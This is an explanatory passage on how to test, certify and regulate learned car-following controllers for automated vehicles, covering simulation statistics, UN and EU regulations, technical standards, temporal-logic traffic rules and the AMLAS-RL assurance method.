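Simulation makes it possible to concentrate on dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. With importance sampling, the developer makes these situations more common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the lead driver brakes to a standstill in one episode out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those. The true crash rate is one in a million, and 50 million ordinary episodes would produce about 50 crashes. If the simulator instead makes the lead driver brake in half of all episodes, 10,000 episodes produce the same 50 crashes. Each counts with a weight equal to the true probability of the situation divided by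 the simulated one, $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The saving is a factor of 5,000, but it depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. The other 5,000 episodes contain no sudden stop, and if none of them ends in a crash, this shows only that the crash rate in ordinary traffic is below about 0.06%, or 600 in a million. The claim of one in a million therefore holds only if the policy practically never crashes in ordinary traffic and the figure of one in 10,000 for sudden stops is right. If real drivers brake like this ten times as often, the crash rate is ten times higher.

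Adaptive stress testing uses a second learning algorithm to search for failures. The algorithm controls the other road users or the sensor errors, and is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for each unlikely event it uses. Over many attempts, it finds crashes that are as likely as possible. These crashes are very useful for debugging, but they don't give a failure rate. The search can also miss failures, so an assessor who treats an empty result as evidence of safety has to assume that the algorithm would have found a likely failure if one existed.

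With a scenario catalogue, the developer lists situations such as cut-ins and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, tests the policy in each over a range of speeds and distances, and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. This assumes that the frequencies are right and the list is complete. If the catalogue covers 99.9% of driving and the policy never fails in the catalogued situations, the overall failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

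Recorded crashes are one source for such a catalogue. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a list of human drivers' crashes cannot include new kinds that only an automated car would cause.

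### From the simulator to the road

These results apply only to simulated traffic. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between the simulator and the road in the probability of any event in an episode. The failure rate on the road is then at most $\epsilon$ above the simulated rate, and the mean cost is at most $1{,}000\,\epsilon$ above the simulated mean. If a simulated test shows a failure rate below 0.5% and the limit is 1%, the test supports the same claim for the road only if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.5%. A simulated mean cost of 20 under a budget of 25 also requires $\epsilon$ to be at most 0.5%. For a failure limit of one in a million, $\epsilon$ would have to be smaller than a millionth.

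Road tests cannot confirm agreement that close. With 300 road journeys, the margin of error on the share of journeys above a given cost is about 8 percentage points, if the same margin has to hold at every cost level. Developers therefore check parts of the simulator separately, comparing braking distances with track tests and simulated drivers with recorded ones. They can also compare how often common events such as short gaps occur in the simulator and on the same real roads. Good agreement on short gaps makes the simulated crash rate more believable, but developers still have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for short gaps is also accurate for crashes.

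The comparison should use journeys driven by the trained policy rather than by people. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, so if simulated drivers always brake to let the car in, the policy may learn to push into gaps that no human driver would try. A simulator could reproduce human driving perfectly and still be badly wrong about those situations. Regulators set further conditions on simulated evidence.

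### After the car is on the road

Traffic also changes after approval. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no crash in Phoenix connected with motorway construction, so crash counts there would not have revealed the problem. Data from the 271.3 million miles would not have revealed it either, because those miles exclude motorways.

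Unsafe steps are common enough to reveal such changes much earlier. Infobae reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. A fleet of that size would complete the 60,000 trips needed for the mean-cost test under Hoeffding's inequality in less than a day. Trips on the same day share weather and roadworks, so they are not fully independent, and sampling over several weeks would be safer. Even so, a fleet could check a cost budget every month, whereas a claim about deaths takes years to check.

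Software updates create a harder problem, because every test in this section applies to a frozen policy. Waymo pools its miles across software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. It relies on a separate internal process to approve each release. Its total grew from 170.7 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, or close to four million a week. If one release ran on the whole fleet for four weeks without a serious-injury crash, that would be just enough to show a rate below the human benchmark. Showing a rate 95% below the benchmark would take about 285 million miles, or well over a year.

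Some of the old evidence can survive an update. The developer can feed recorded journeys to the new network and compare its commands with those of the old one. If every command on a journey is identical, the new network would have driven that journey in the same way. Suppose earlier tests showed a failure rate below 0.5%, and 1,000 randomly chosen journeys show no difference at all. The share of journeys that the update affects is then below 0.3%, so the new failure rate is below 0.8%. (Each of the two figures has 95% confidence, so together they have at least 90%.)

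This works for a small change to one part of the software, such as a new rule for construction sites. Retraining a network usually changes almost every command slightly, so nearly all journeys would count as different and the old failure rate would no longer limit the new one. The developer would have to test the new network from the beginning, although the track measurements and any proof about an unchanged safety filter would still apply.

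## What vehicle regulations and standards ask for

Vehicle rules can limit how a car behaves, what results from its behaviour, or how its maker works. For the car-following task, a behaviour limit might be a minimum gap of 27 metres at 60 km/h, and an outcome limit might be one death per ten million hours of driving. A process rule might require the maker to investigate every crash during testing. A budget for unsafe steps limits behaviour, so it fits most easily into rules of the first kind. The newest international rules, however, rely mainly on process.

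### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which both set rules for automated driving systems. They take the same approach to safety but have different legal force because they come under different treaties.

Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a government authority has to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and other countries that apply the regulation then accept that approval. The global regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each member is expected to start its own process for adopting some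 or all of the text. A member that finds it can't do so has to tell WP.29 why. The global regulation therefore doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet either. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to members on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as "roughly one month", which cannot be right for this regulation. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who expects January 2027.

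The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that may ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that they don't cover ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control. Regulation No. 185 would therefore cover a learned car-following policy that is part of a complete automated driving system, but not one used as cruise control with a driver in charge. The regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

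### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it keeps the product safe from design to retirement. An auditor checks this system. Proposed guidance, summarised in the document index GlobalAutoRegs, would have the authority verify that the company's safety policy covers its principles, its organisation, the inherent risks of its work and the way it involves staff in a culture of safety. These requirements apply to the company's processes, so a company could meet all of them and still train a controller that follows the vehicle ahead too closely, although meeting them should make it more likely to notice the problem.

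The second requirement is a safety case for the vehicle itself. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's proposal for the global regulation, requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers also have to show that their test environments are credible. They therefore have to address the gap between simulator and road with evidence, but the general credibility requirement sets no limit on the size of that gap.

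After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Each vehicle also carries a data recorder for automated driving.

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A developer could therefore put "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" into a safety case, but would have to justify the number 25, and the authority would have to judge that justification.

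This approach makes sense because a minibus crossing a campus at 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway need different limits, and because a manufacturer can tune a vehicle to pass any test whose details it knows. But the approach depends heavily on the assessor's expertise. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal for a working group on the subject, warns that approval authorities and the laboratories they use lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers use machine learning to develop safety functions.

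Assessors can still run their own tests. The European Commission's draft guidance from April 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, lets them choose scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case. They may run the tests in simulation and choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. For example, if the safety case claims that the car keeps a safe distance behind motorcycles, an assessor could choose new motorcycle scenarios and count the unsafe steps.

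The draft guidance is less firm about how many tests are enough. For tests of how people use the system, it encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. But for tests of the fallback manoeuvre, the Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and instead asked manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios. The authority would therefore have no common threshold for judging whether 50 or 5,000 successful fallbacks were enough.

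Three months after Regulation No. 185 was adopted, the United Kingdom submitted a paper listing inconsistencies between the regulation's requirements and its provisions for assessment by authorities. GlobalAutoRegs reports that some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The United Kingdom asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. WP.29's working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, final drafts are due no later than January 2029.

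The monitoring rules are a more promising place for a quantity like a cost. A Commission paper from October 2026 discusses safety performance indicators, which measure how safely vehicles drive in service. Lagging indicators count harm, such as injuries, while leading indicators count earlier signs of danger, such as near misses. A count of unsafe following steps would be a leading indicator.

The Commission tested two such measures, following distance and time to collision, on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study that recorded ordinary people driving. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, following distance ranks the crash as more dangerous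 about 88% of the time.

That supports using short gaps as a cost, though less strongly than the score suggests. A car is always close to the vehicle ahead just before hitting it, so a short gap can identify a crash without giving much warning. The score also doesn't show how many crashes a fleet would avoid if its cars spent half as much time too close.

### A competent and careful human driver

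Both UN instruments require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This requirement limits outcomes but sets no numerical threshold. It is stricter than requiring the system to be as safe as the average driver.

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal for applying the benchmark of a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer would explain how it defines such a driver and how it accounts for national differences. It could compare its vehicle with a reference driver, compare particular behaviours, or do both, and the proposal does not presume that any one approach is better. If the manufacturer uses data about a population of drivers, it has to select and interpret the data appropriately.

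This freedom makes a large difference. The two human crash rates for San Francisco in the Waymo comparisons already differ by a factor of five, and both describe drivers in general. No rate exists for careful drivers, so a manufacturer has to estimate one. It might remove crashes that involved alcohol or speeding from the data, but it would then also have to estimate how many miles the careful drivers covered.

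A reference driver avoids this problem, because an assessor can put a model of the driver in the same situation as the car. UN Regulation No. 157, an older regulation for automated lane keeping, includes such a model in its guidance. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another vehicle is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If this driver would have avoided the crash, the automated car should avoid it too. The comparison is easy to repeat, but it covers only the situations for which a model exists.

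### Following distances and cut-ins in Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 also states limits on behaviour with numbers. Lexploria, a legal research site, reproduces the 2021 version, which applies at speeds up to 60 km/h. (Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.) The minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed:

| Speed | Minimum time gap | Minimum distance |
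|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

The time gap changes linearly between the listed speeds. At 55 km/h it is 1.55 seconds, or 23.7 metres. The distance may never be less than 2 metres. At 60 km/h the rule allows a slightly shorter distance than the RSS formula, which requires about 30 metres with the braking and response figures used earlier.

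A developer could turn this rule into a cost of 1 for each step when the gap is below the minimum. But the regulation sets no budget. It allows a temporary shortfall when another road user causes it, for example by cutting in. The car must then restore the distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. A policy that caused a two-second shortfall on every journey would meet a budget of 25 steps but break the regulation. To use the cost in a safety case, the developer would have to separate shortfalls caused by the policy from those caused by other road users.

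The cut-in rule deals with the same difficulty by specifying which crashes the car must avoid. Suppose a slower vehicle enters the lane at a constant speed, after moving visibly sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment satisfies

$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second and the result is in seconds. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the two speeds match. Multiplying it by the closing speed gives the distance this takes. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the car must avoid a crash if the other vehicle enters more than 3.8 metres ahead. At 10 m/s, the distance is 11.8 metres.

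This limit applies to every cut-in within its conditions, so good behaviour in one case can't compensate for a crash in another. It is also possible to meet, unlike a rule against ever being too close to another vehicle. Outside the stated conditions, the regulation applies the general standard of a competent and careful human driver.

The regulation handles pedestrians in a similar way. In one test, a pedestrian crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h, on course to be hit within 0.2 metres of the middle of the car. The car must avoid the collision at every speed up to its maximum. Because the test uses a physical dummy, nobody has to define which images contain a pedestrian, which a formal proof would require. However, passing the test provides limited evidence about pedestrians who step out from behind a van.

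Even with physical tests, someone has to decide whom the car must avoid. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a representative of Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that Regulation No. 185 count animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question to a later meeting. A developer who writes a collision cost has to make the same decision about dogs, deer and hares.

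### A death rate per hour

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles include a numerical limit on outcomes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first published, gives an indicative acceptance criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026. "Indicative" means that a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles carry no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

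To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this rate, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. One car driving nonstop would take 3,400 years. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the distance would be about 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Manufacturers can't drive that far before approval, so they have to argue for safety using evidence from less severe events, simulation and tests of separate components.

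The criterion is demanding compared with the death rate on American roads. The 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, comes to about 2.7 per ten million hours at the same average speed of 25 miles per hour. Because the criterion is a rate per hour, it also allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. A shuttle averaging 12.5 miles per hour could cause twice as many deaths per mile as a car averaging 25 and still meet it.

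If the cost of an episode is its number of deaths, the criterion would translate into an average cost budget of about 2.8 in a billion for a 100-second episode, or one death in 360 million episodes. At this rate, an ordinary training run would almost certainly contain no deaths for the multiplier to respond to. The developer would have to train on more common signs of danger instead.

### Approval of a frozen policy

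Statistical tests apply to one fixed version of a network, and in practice an approval does too. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which WP.29 adopted that June, recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and says that updates to AI software should not significantly change certified functions unless the certification process resumes. The document is non-binding guidance. Its drafters first proposed it as a resolution, then chose the weaker title because the subject was still developing.

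The manufacturers' association OICA had taken a similar position two years earlier. In a discussion of *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper by the international motoring federation FIA, OICA's expert agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to the original approval. FIA preferred supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and called this a conservative position. Reinforcement learning would fall outside that preference, though it can still produce a network that never changes after training.

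An approval authority therefore assesses, in effect, a frozen policy. If the cars in a fleet kept adjusting their own weights on the road, they would soon differ from the car the authority had examined and from each other. The maker can still collect data from the fleet and retrain the network at its premises, but then has to establish whether the new version needs a new approval.

"Significantly" is hard to interpret when applied to a neural network, because retraining can alter the network's commands without changing the list of functions. A small change may matter only at a junction. The working group for Regulation No. 185 has listed software updates and their thresholds as future topics. Measuring the change in cost on a fixed set of scenarios could help define such a threshold, though it would miss any hazard that the cost does not include.

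A controller's behaviour can still change after its weights are frozen. If a car keeps updating its Lagrange multiplier on the road, as in the method by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an approval would have to cover the update rule and every value the multiplier can take.

Regulators may change how they treat model updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and changes to the model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one aim is to avoid a new approval for each model update. This would make frequent improvements easier, but a good update procedure is weaker evidence than a new test of the updated network.

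Japan has separately raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. It points out that these systems are hard to inspect, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes that the working group first identify the problems, then consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

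### Five technical standards

Manufacturers also use technical standards to organise their work and evidence. These are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The five most relevant ones deal with different parts of the problem:

| Standard | Subject | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Mostly process, with target rates for hardware failures |
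| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system without a fault | Process, with limits on outcomes that the developer sets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Process |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Process |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about other road users | Process, with values that the developer chooses |

ISO 26262 covers hazards such as a damaged chip making the car accelerate towards a lorry. Developers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The strictest grade has a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This target does not cover a network's bad decisions, because a frozen network without randomness makes the same mistake every time it receives the same inputs.

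A policy that tailgates motorcycles because it saw too few of them in training has no fault in this sense, since every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It requires the developer to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, including previously unknown ones, and to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The developer then derives a testing target from the criterion. For example, a criterion of one crash per million kilometres could become a target of three million kilometres without a crash. The standard doesn't set the criterion itself, so a claim of compliance means little unless the developer states the criterion used.

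ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI components. It covers the choice and quality of training data, requirements for the trained component, testing, and monitoring after release. For a constrained policy, the training records, cost function and simulated traffic would be relevant evidence. The specification gives no numerical limit for how often a learned controller may follow too closely.

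UL 4600 concerns the safety case as a whole. It lists subjects the case has to address, so an assessor can notice if a developer has left out, say, maintenance or the behaviour of cyclists. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that would reveal a false assumption after release. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance or prescribe a particular road test.

IEEE 2846 identifies the assumptions about other road users that a safety model such as RSS needs in common situations. For a car ahead, these include its maximum deceleration. The standard does not set the values, so the developer still has to justify choosing 8 m/s² rather than 6 or 10.

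### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

No American federal agency approves an automated vehicle before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. These mostly set performance requirements for equipment such as brakes and lights, so a car can meet all of them even if its learned policy drives badly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles.

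Federal oversight of driving behaviour comes mainly after incidents. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA is seeking to renew that requirement with less paperwork and a stronger focus on safety-critical information. The requirement regulates process and sets no number of crashes at which a vehicle is automatically taken off the road. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, management systems and testing, with comments due a year later.

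The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This limit on outcomes is set in words almost the same as the UN's, so developers have the same problem of turning it into a number. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN framework to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

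China supports the UN rules and is also writing its own. Its representative told the working party's January 2026 meeting that the national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. In China, manufacturers may therefore have to meet specific requirements on matters that the global regulation leaves to their safety cases.

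## Writing a safety requirement as a limit that can be checked

Regulations and standards mostly leave manufacturers to choose their own limits and justify them in a safety case. "The car keeps a safe distance" gives an assessor nothing to test, and "cost limit 25" is not much better. A checkable limit needs six things:

| What the limit needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A quantity that others can measure without the developer's reward code | The assessor has to trust the developer's own count of unsafe steps |
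| A threshold | Nobody knows whether a result of 20 is a pass |
| A scenario distribution | The developer can halve the mean cost by adding an equal number of journeys on empty roads |
| A confidence level | Ten good journeys can pass as proof |
| A fixed software version | The network in the car may differ from the one that passed |
| Access for the assessor | The developer runs the test and can leave out bad results |

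Violations of a safety limit need to be measured independently of the function that the planner enforces. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of human drivers to learn a function that scores how unusual each small movement of a car is. Its planner keeps this score below 0.05, and the paper reports that the plans broke the learned limit 0.0% of the time. But the violations were counted with the same function that the planner enforces, so the result shows mainly that the planner works as designed. If the function gives a dangerous movement a low score, the test will not reveal it.

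The same planner also has a fixed minimum gap of 10 metres at speeds up to 50 km/h. Anyone can measure this gap and compare it with the minimum of about 21 metres that UN Regulation No. 157 requires at 50 km/h.

### From traffic law to a logical rule

German law requires drivers to generally keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. People can follow this rule, but a program needs exact meanings for "generally" and "enough". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits the translation into two steps. Codification expresses the rule's structure in logic, using named conditions such as "enough distance". Exceptions go into the "if" part of the rule. Concretisation then defines each condition exactly, using details such as braking strengths and reaction times.

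One contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses two formulas to handle the word "generally". One is true only if the car has certainly complied, and the other only if it has certainly broken the law. The second might apply only above 10 m/s and outside convoys. A car that follows closely at 8 m/s in a queue may satisfy neither formula, so a person has to judge the case. This approach is faithful to the law but prevents a program from scoring every journey.

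For the car-following task, the rule could be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{vehicle ahead} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in} \;\Rightarrow\; g > d_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

This formula is written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some time in the last three seconds". The gap is $g$, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the RSS distance calculated with the braking and response figures used earlier. In words, the gap must exceed the safe distance whenever there is a vehicle ahead and nobody has cut in during the last three seconds.

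The exception is necessary because a cut-in can make a breach unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, which requires a gap of 40.4 metres, and another driver pulls in 15 metres ahead at the same speed. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², the actual gap grows and the required gap shrinks, so the car complies again after about two seconds.

However, the exception lets the car do anything for three seconds, even accelerate towards the other vehicle, so the developer needs a second rule against that. Choosing three seconds also involves a judgement about how hard the car should brake. If the other driver pulls in at 15 m/s instead of 20, gentle braking leaves the gap too small after three seconds. The car has to brake at about 4 m/s² to restore the distance in two seconds.

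A parked car satisfies the rule too, because it has no vehicle to follow. An assessor therefore needs to know how much of the test the car spent behind another vehicle.

A rule written as a checkable limit does not depend on how the controller works. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks driving actions proposed by a large language model against formal traffic rules before the car carries them out. Its goal is "legal safety", which means that the car itself cannot cause a rule violation. This definition excuses the car when another driver cuts in, but someone still has to decide who caused the violation.

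### From a rule to a margin

A rule is either true or false, so it treats a gap one centimetre short like a gap 30 metres short. Signal temporal logic also gives each rule a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the car complies and negative if it doesn't. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use the standard definition, which builds the number from the parts of the rule:

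- The condition $g > d_{\text{safe}}$ has robustness $g - d_{\text{safe}}$, in metres.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

If the margin at four moments is 6, 2, −3 and 4 metres, "always keep the distance" has a robustness of −3. Robustness is the margin at the worst moment and does not measure how long the car was too close. A car that is three metres short for one step scores the same as one that is three metres short for 500 steps.

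Conditions measured in different units are also hard to combine. If the car is 3 metres too close and 2 m/s too fast, joining the two conditions with "and" gives −3, the lower of −3 and −2, although metres and metres per second are not comparable. Rescaling the values helps, but the choice of scale then affects which breach looks worse.

In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) avoid mixed units by measuring how likely a condition is to stay true or false. They simulate 1,000 possible paths for the car over the next 1.5 seconds and calculate how often the condition keeps its present value. They rescale the result to between −1 and 1, and train a statistical model that can estimate it in about four milliseconds. They argue that hand-written margins for complicated conditions, such as whether two vehicles share a lane, can leave out important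 variables.

This kind of margin is probably more useful to a planner than to an assessor, who could not reproduce its value without the simulated paths and the statistical model. By contrast, anyone with the positions and speeds of the two cars and the agreed braking figures can recalculate a margin in metres.

### From a margin to a training cost

A developer who trains with a cost budget usually keeps only the last part of the rule, setting the cost to 1 when the gap is below $d_{\text{safe}}$ and 0 otherwise. Unlike the margin, this cost reflects how long a breach lasted but not how far the gap fell below $d_{\text{safe}}$.

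The cut-in exception is awkward to include because the car-following policy observes its speed, the gap and the closing rate, but not whether another vehicle cut in two seconds ago. Two situations with identical observations could therefore have different costs. The developer can add a timer to the observations or drop the exception.

Dropping it makes the cost depend on other drivers. The cut-in at 20 m/s adds about 20 unsafe steps even if the car responds well. If simulated traffic produces one such cut-in every two journeys, these cut-ins use up about 10 of the 25 steps in the budget. On a busier road with two per journey, they would add about 40 steps and put the car over budget, even though it responds just as well.

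Averaging then turns a rule that had to hold at every moment into a limit on the mean number of bad moments, with all the gaps in protection that come with using an average.

### From a cost to an acceptance test

An acceptance test can check some parts of the rule that training left out, because the controller does not have to learn from the test. The assessor can score each journey as a pass or a fail under the full rule, including the cut-in exception and the ban on accelerating towards a vehicle that has just pulled in. The claim would then be that fewer than 1% of journeys contain a breach, at 95% confidence.

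The test needs an exact definition of each scenario as well as of the rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses temporal logic to define dangerous traffic situations from an international standard. Descriptions of disturbances mostly use "eventually" and "until", because the disturbance has to happen at some point, whereas rules mostly use "always". With definitions like these, a program can sort recorded journeys by type, and two assessors will agree on which ones contain a cut-in.

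A fixed three-second exception is crude. In their trajectory-repair work, Lin, Xing and colleagues define the time-to-comply as the latest moment at which a car could still switch to a plan that obeys the rule. For a finer test, an assessor could calculate this time for each recorded breach and excuse the car only if no such moment existed.

This would be fairer, but it has two weaknesses. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible movement, so the method checks only a few, such as full braking and full steering. It can therefore miss a way to comply and excuse a breach that the car could have avoided. The answer also depends on how far back the search goes, because a car that had slowed down ten seconds earlier could have avoided almost any cut-in.

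If the test equipment can misjudge the gap by half a metre, a car that follows at exactly the safe distance will pass or fail by chance. The test plan has to specify beforehand whether a result within the measurement error of the limit counts as a pass or a fail.

### Why training and acceptance need different limits

Lagrangian training pushes a policy's mean cost toward the training budget. If the budget and the acceptance limit are both 25, a policy with a true mean of 25 will measure above the limit in roughly half of all tests. Setting the budget below the limit leaves a margin for chance variation in test results and for differences between the simulator and the road.

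It can also make the test much shorter. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 30, lowering the measured mean from 20 to 15 cuts the episodes needed under the empirical Bernstein inequality from about 2,500 to about 1,100. But a stricter budget does not guarantee a lower cost, as Tetteh and Fleming's results showed, so the developer has to measure the margin training produced.

The test should also use a different measure from training. A 0-or-1 cost stays the same however far the gap falls below the minimum. Suppose two policies each spend 20 steps per journey below the minimum at 20 m/s, one at a gap of 39 metres and the other at 3 metres. Their training costs are equal, but their worst margins are −1.4 and −37.4 metres, so a test that records the margin shows how much closer the second policy gets.

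A separately written measure also catches ordinary programming mistakes. Suppose the training code measures the gap between two cars from centre to centre instead of bumper to bumper. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, this overstates every gap by 4.5 metres. The policy learns to drive 4.5 metres too close with a recorded cost of zero, and a test that reuses the code will also give a cost of zero.

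Only the test scenarios have to stay private. The developer still needs to know the rule and the threshold, or the test would be unfair.

### AMLAS and reinforcement learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. The method has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety case's argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, reports 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

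AMLAS treats acceptable risk as an input, so the developer has to take the threshold from regulations, experts or a comparison with existing systems. AMLAS helps more with translating a requirement from one form to the next. A developer who turns a requirement into formal properties has to justify in writing that the properties capture its meaning.

An example from the guidance shows why this is difficult. The system has to identify pedestrians near a crossing, and this is translated into a requirement that every box the network draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary. Taken literally, this requirement is met by a network that never draws a box, so a second requirement about missed pedestrians is needed.

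AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to divide, so developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the system.

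Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, stay out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Training subtracted fixed penalties for unsafe zones and collisions from the reward. The column headings give the requirements as the teams tested them:

| Test | Reached goal (at least 60%) | Mean steps in unsafe zones (at most 20) | Collisions (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
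| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three limits in both sets of random trials, but it failed two when it started close to the obstacle, a situation that random trials seldom produce. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the planning stage. The failures are also good evidence for having someone other than the developers choose the test scenarios.

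The example also shows how a test can differ from the written requirement. The written requirement is that the vehicle will not spend more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, which sounds like a limit on every mission. The tests compare the average with 20, so many individual missions could have exceeded 20 steps. The 60% requirement has no confidence level. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would reach 60.8% or better in about one in nine sets of 500 trials.

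The published formal properties contain an error. The definitions use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties require code 2 in at least 60% of missions and code 3 in at most 10%, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a printing error, but a written justification and a second reader should catch errors like it.

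### A safety-case fragment for following distance

For the car-following policy, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
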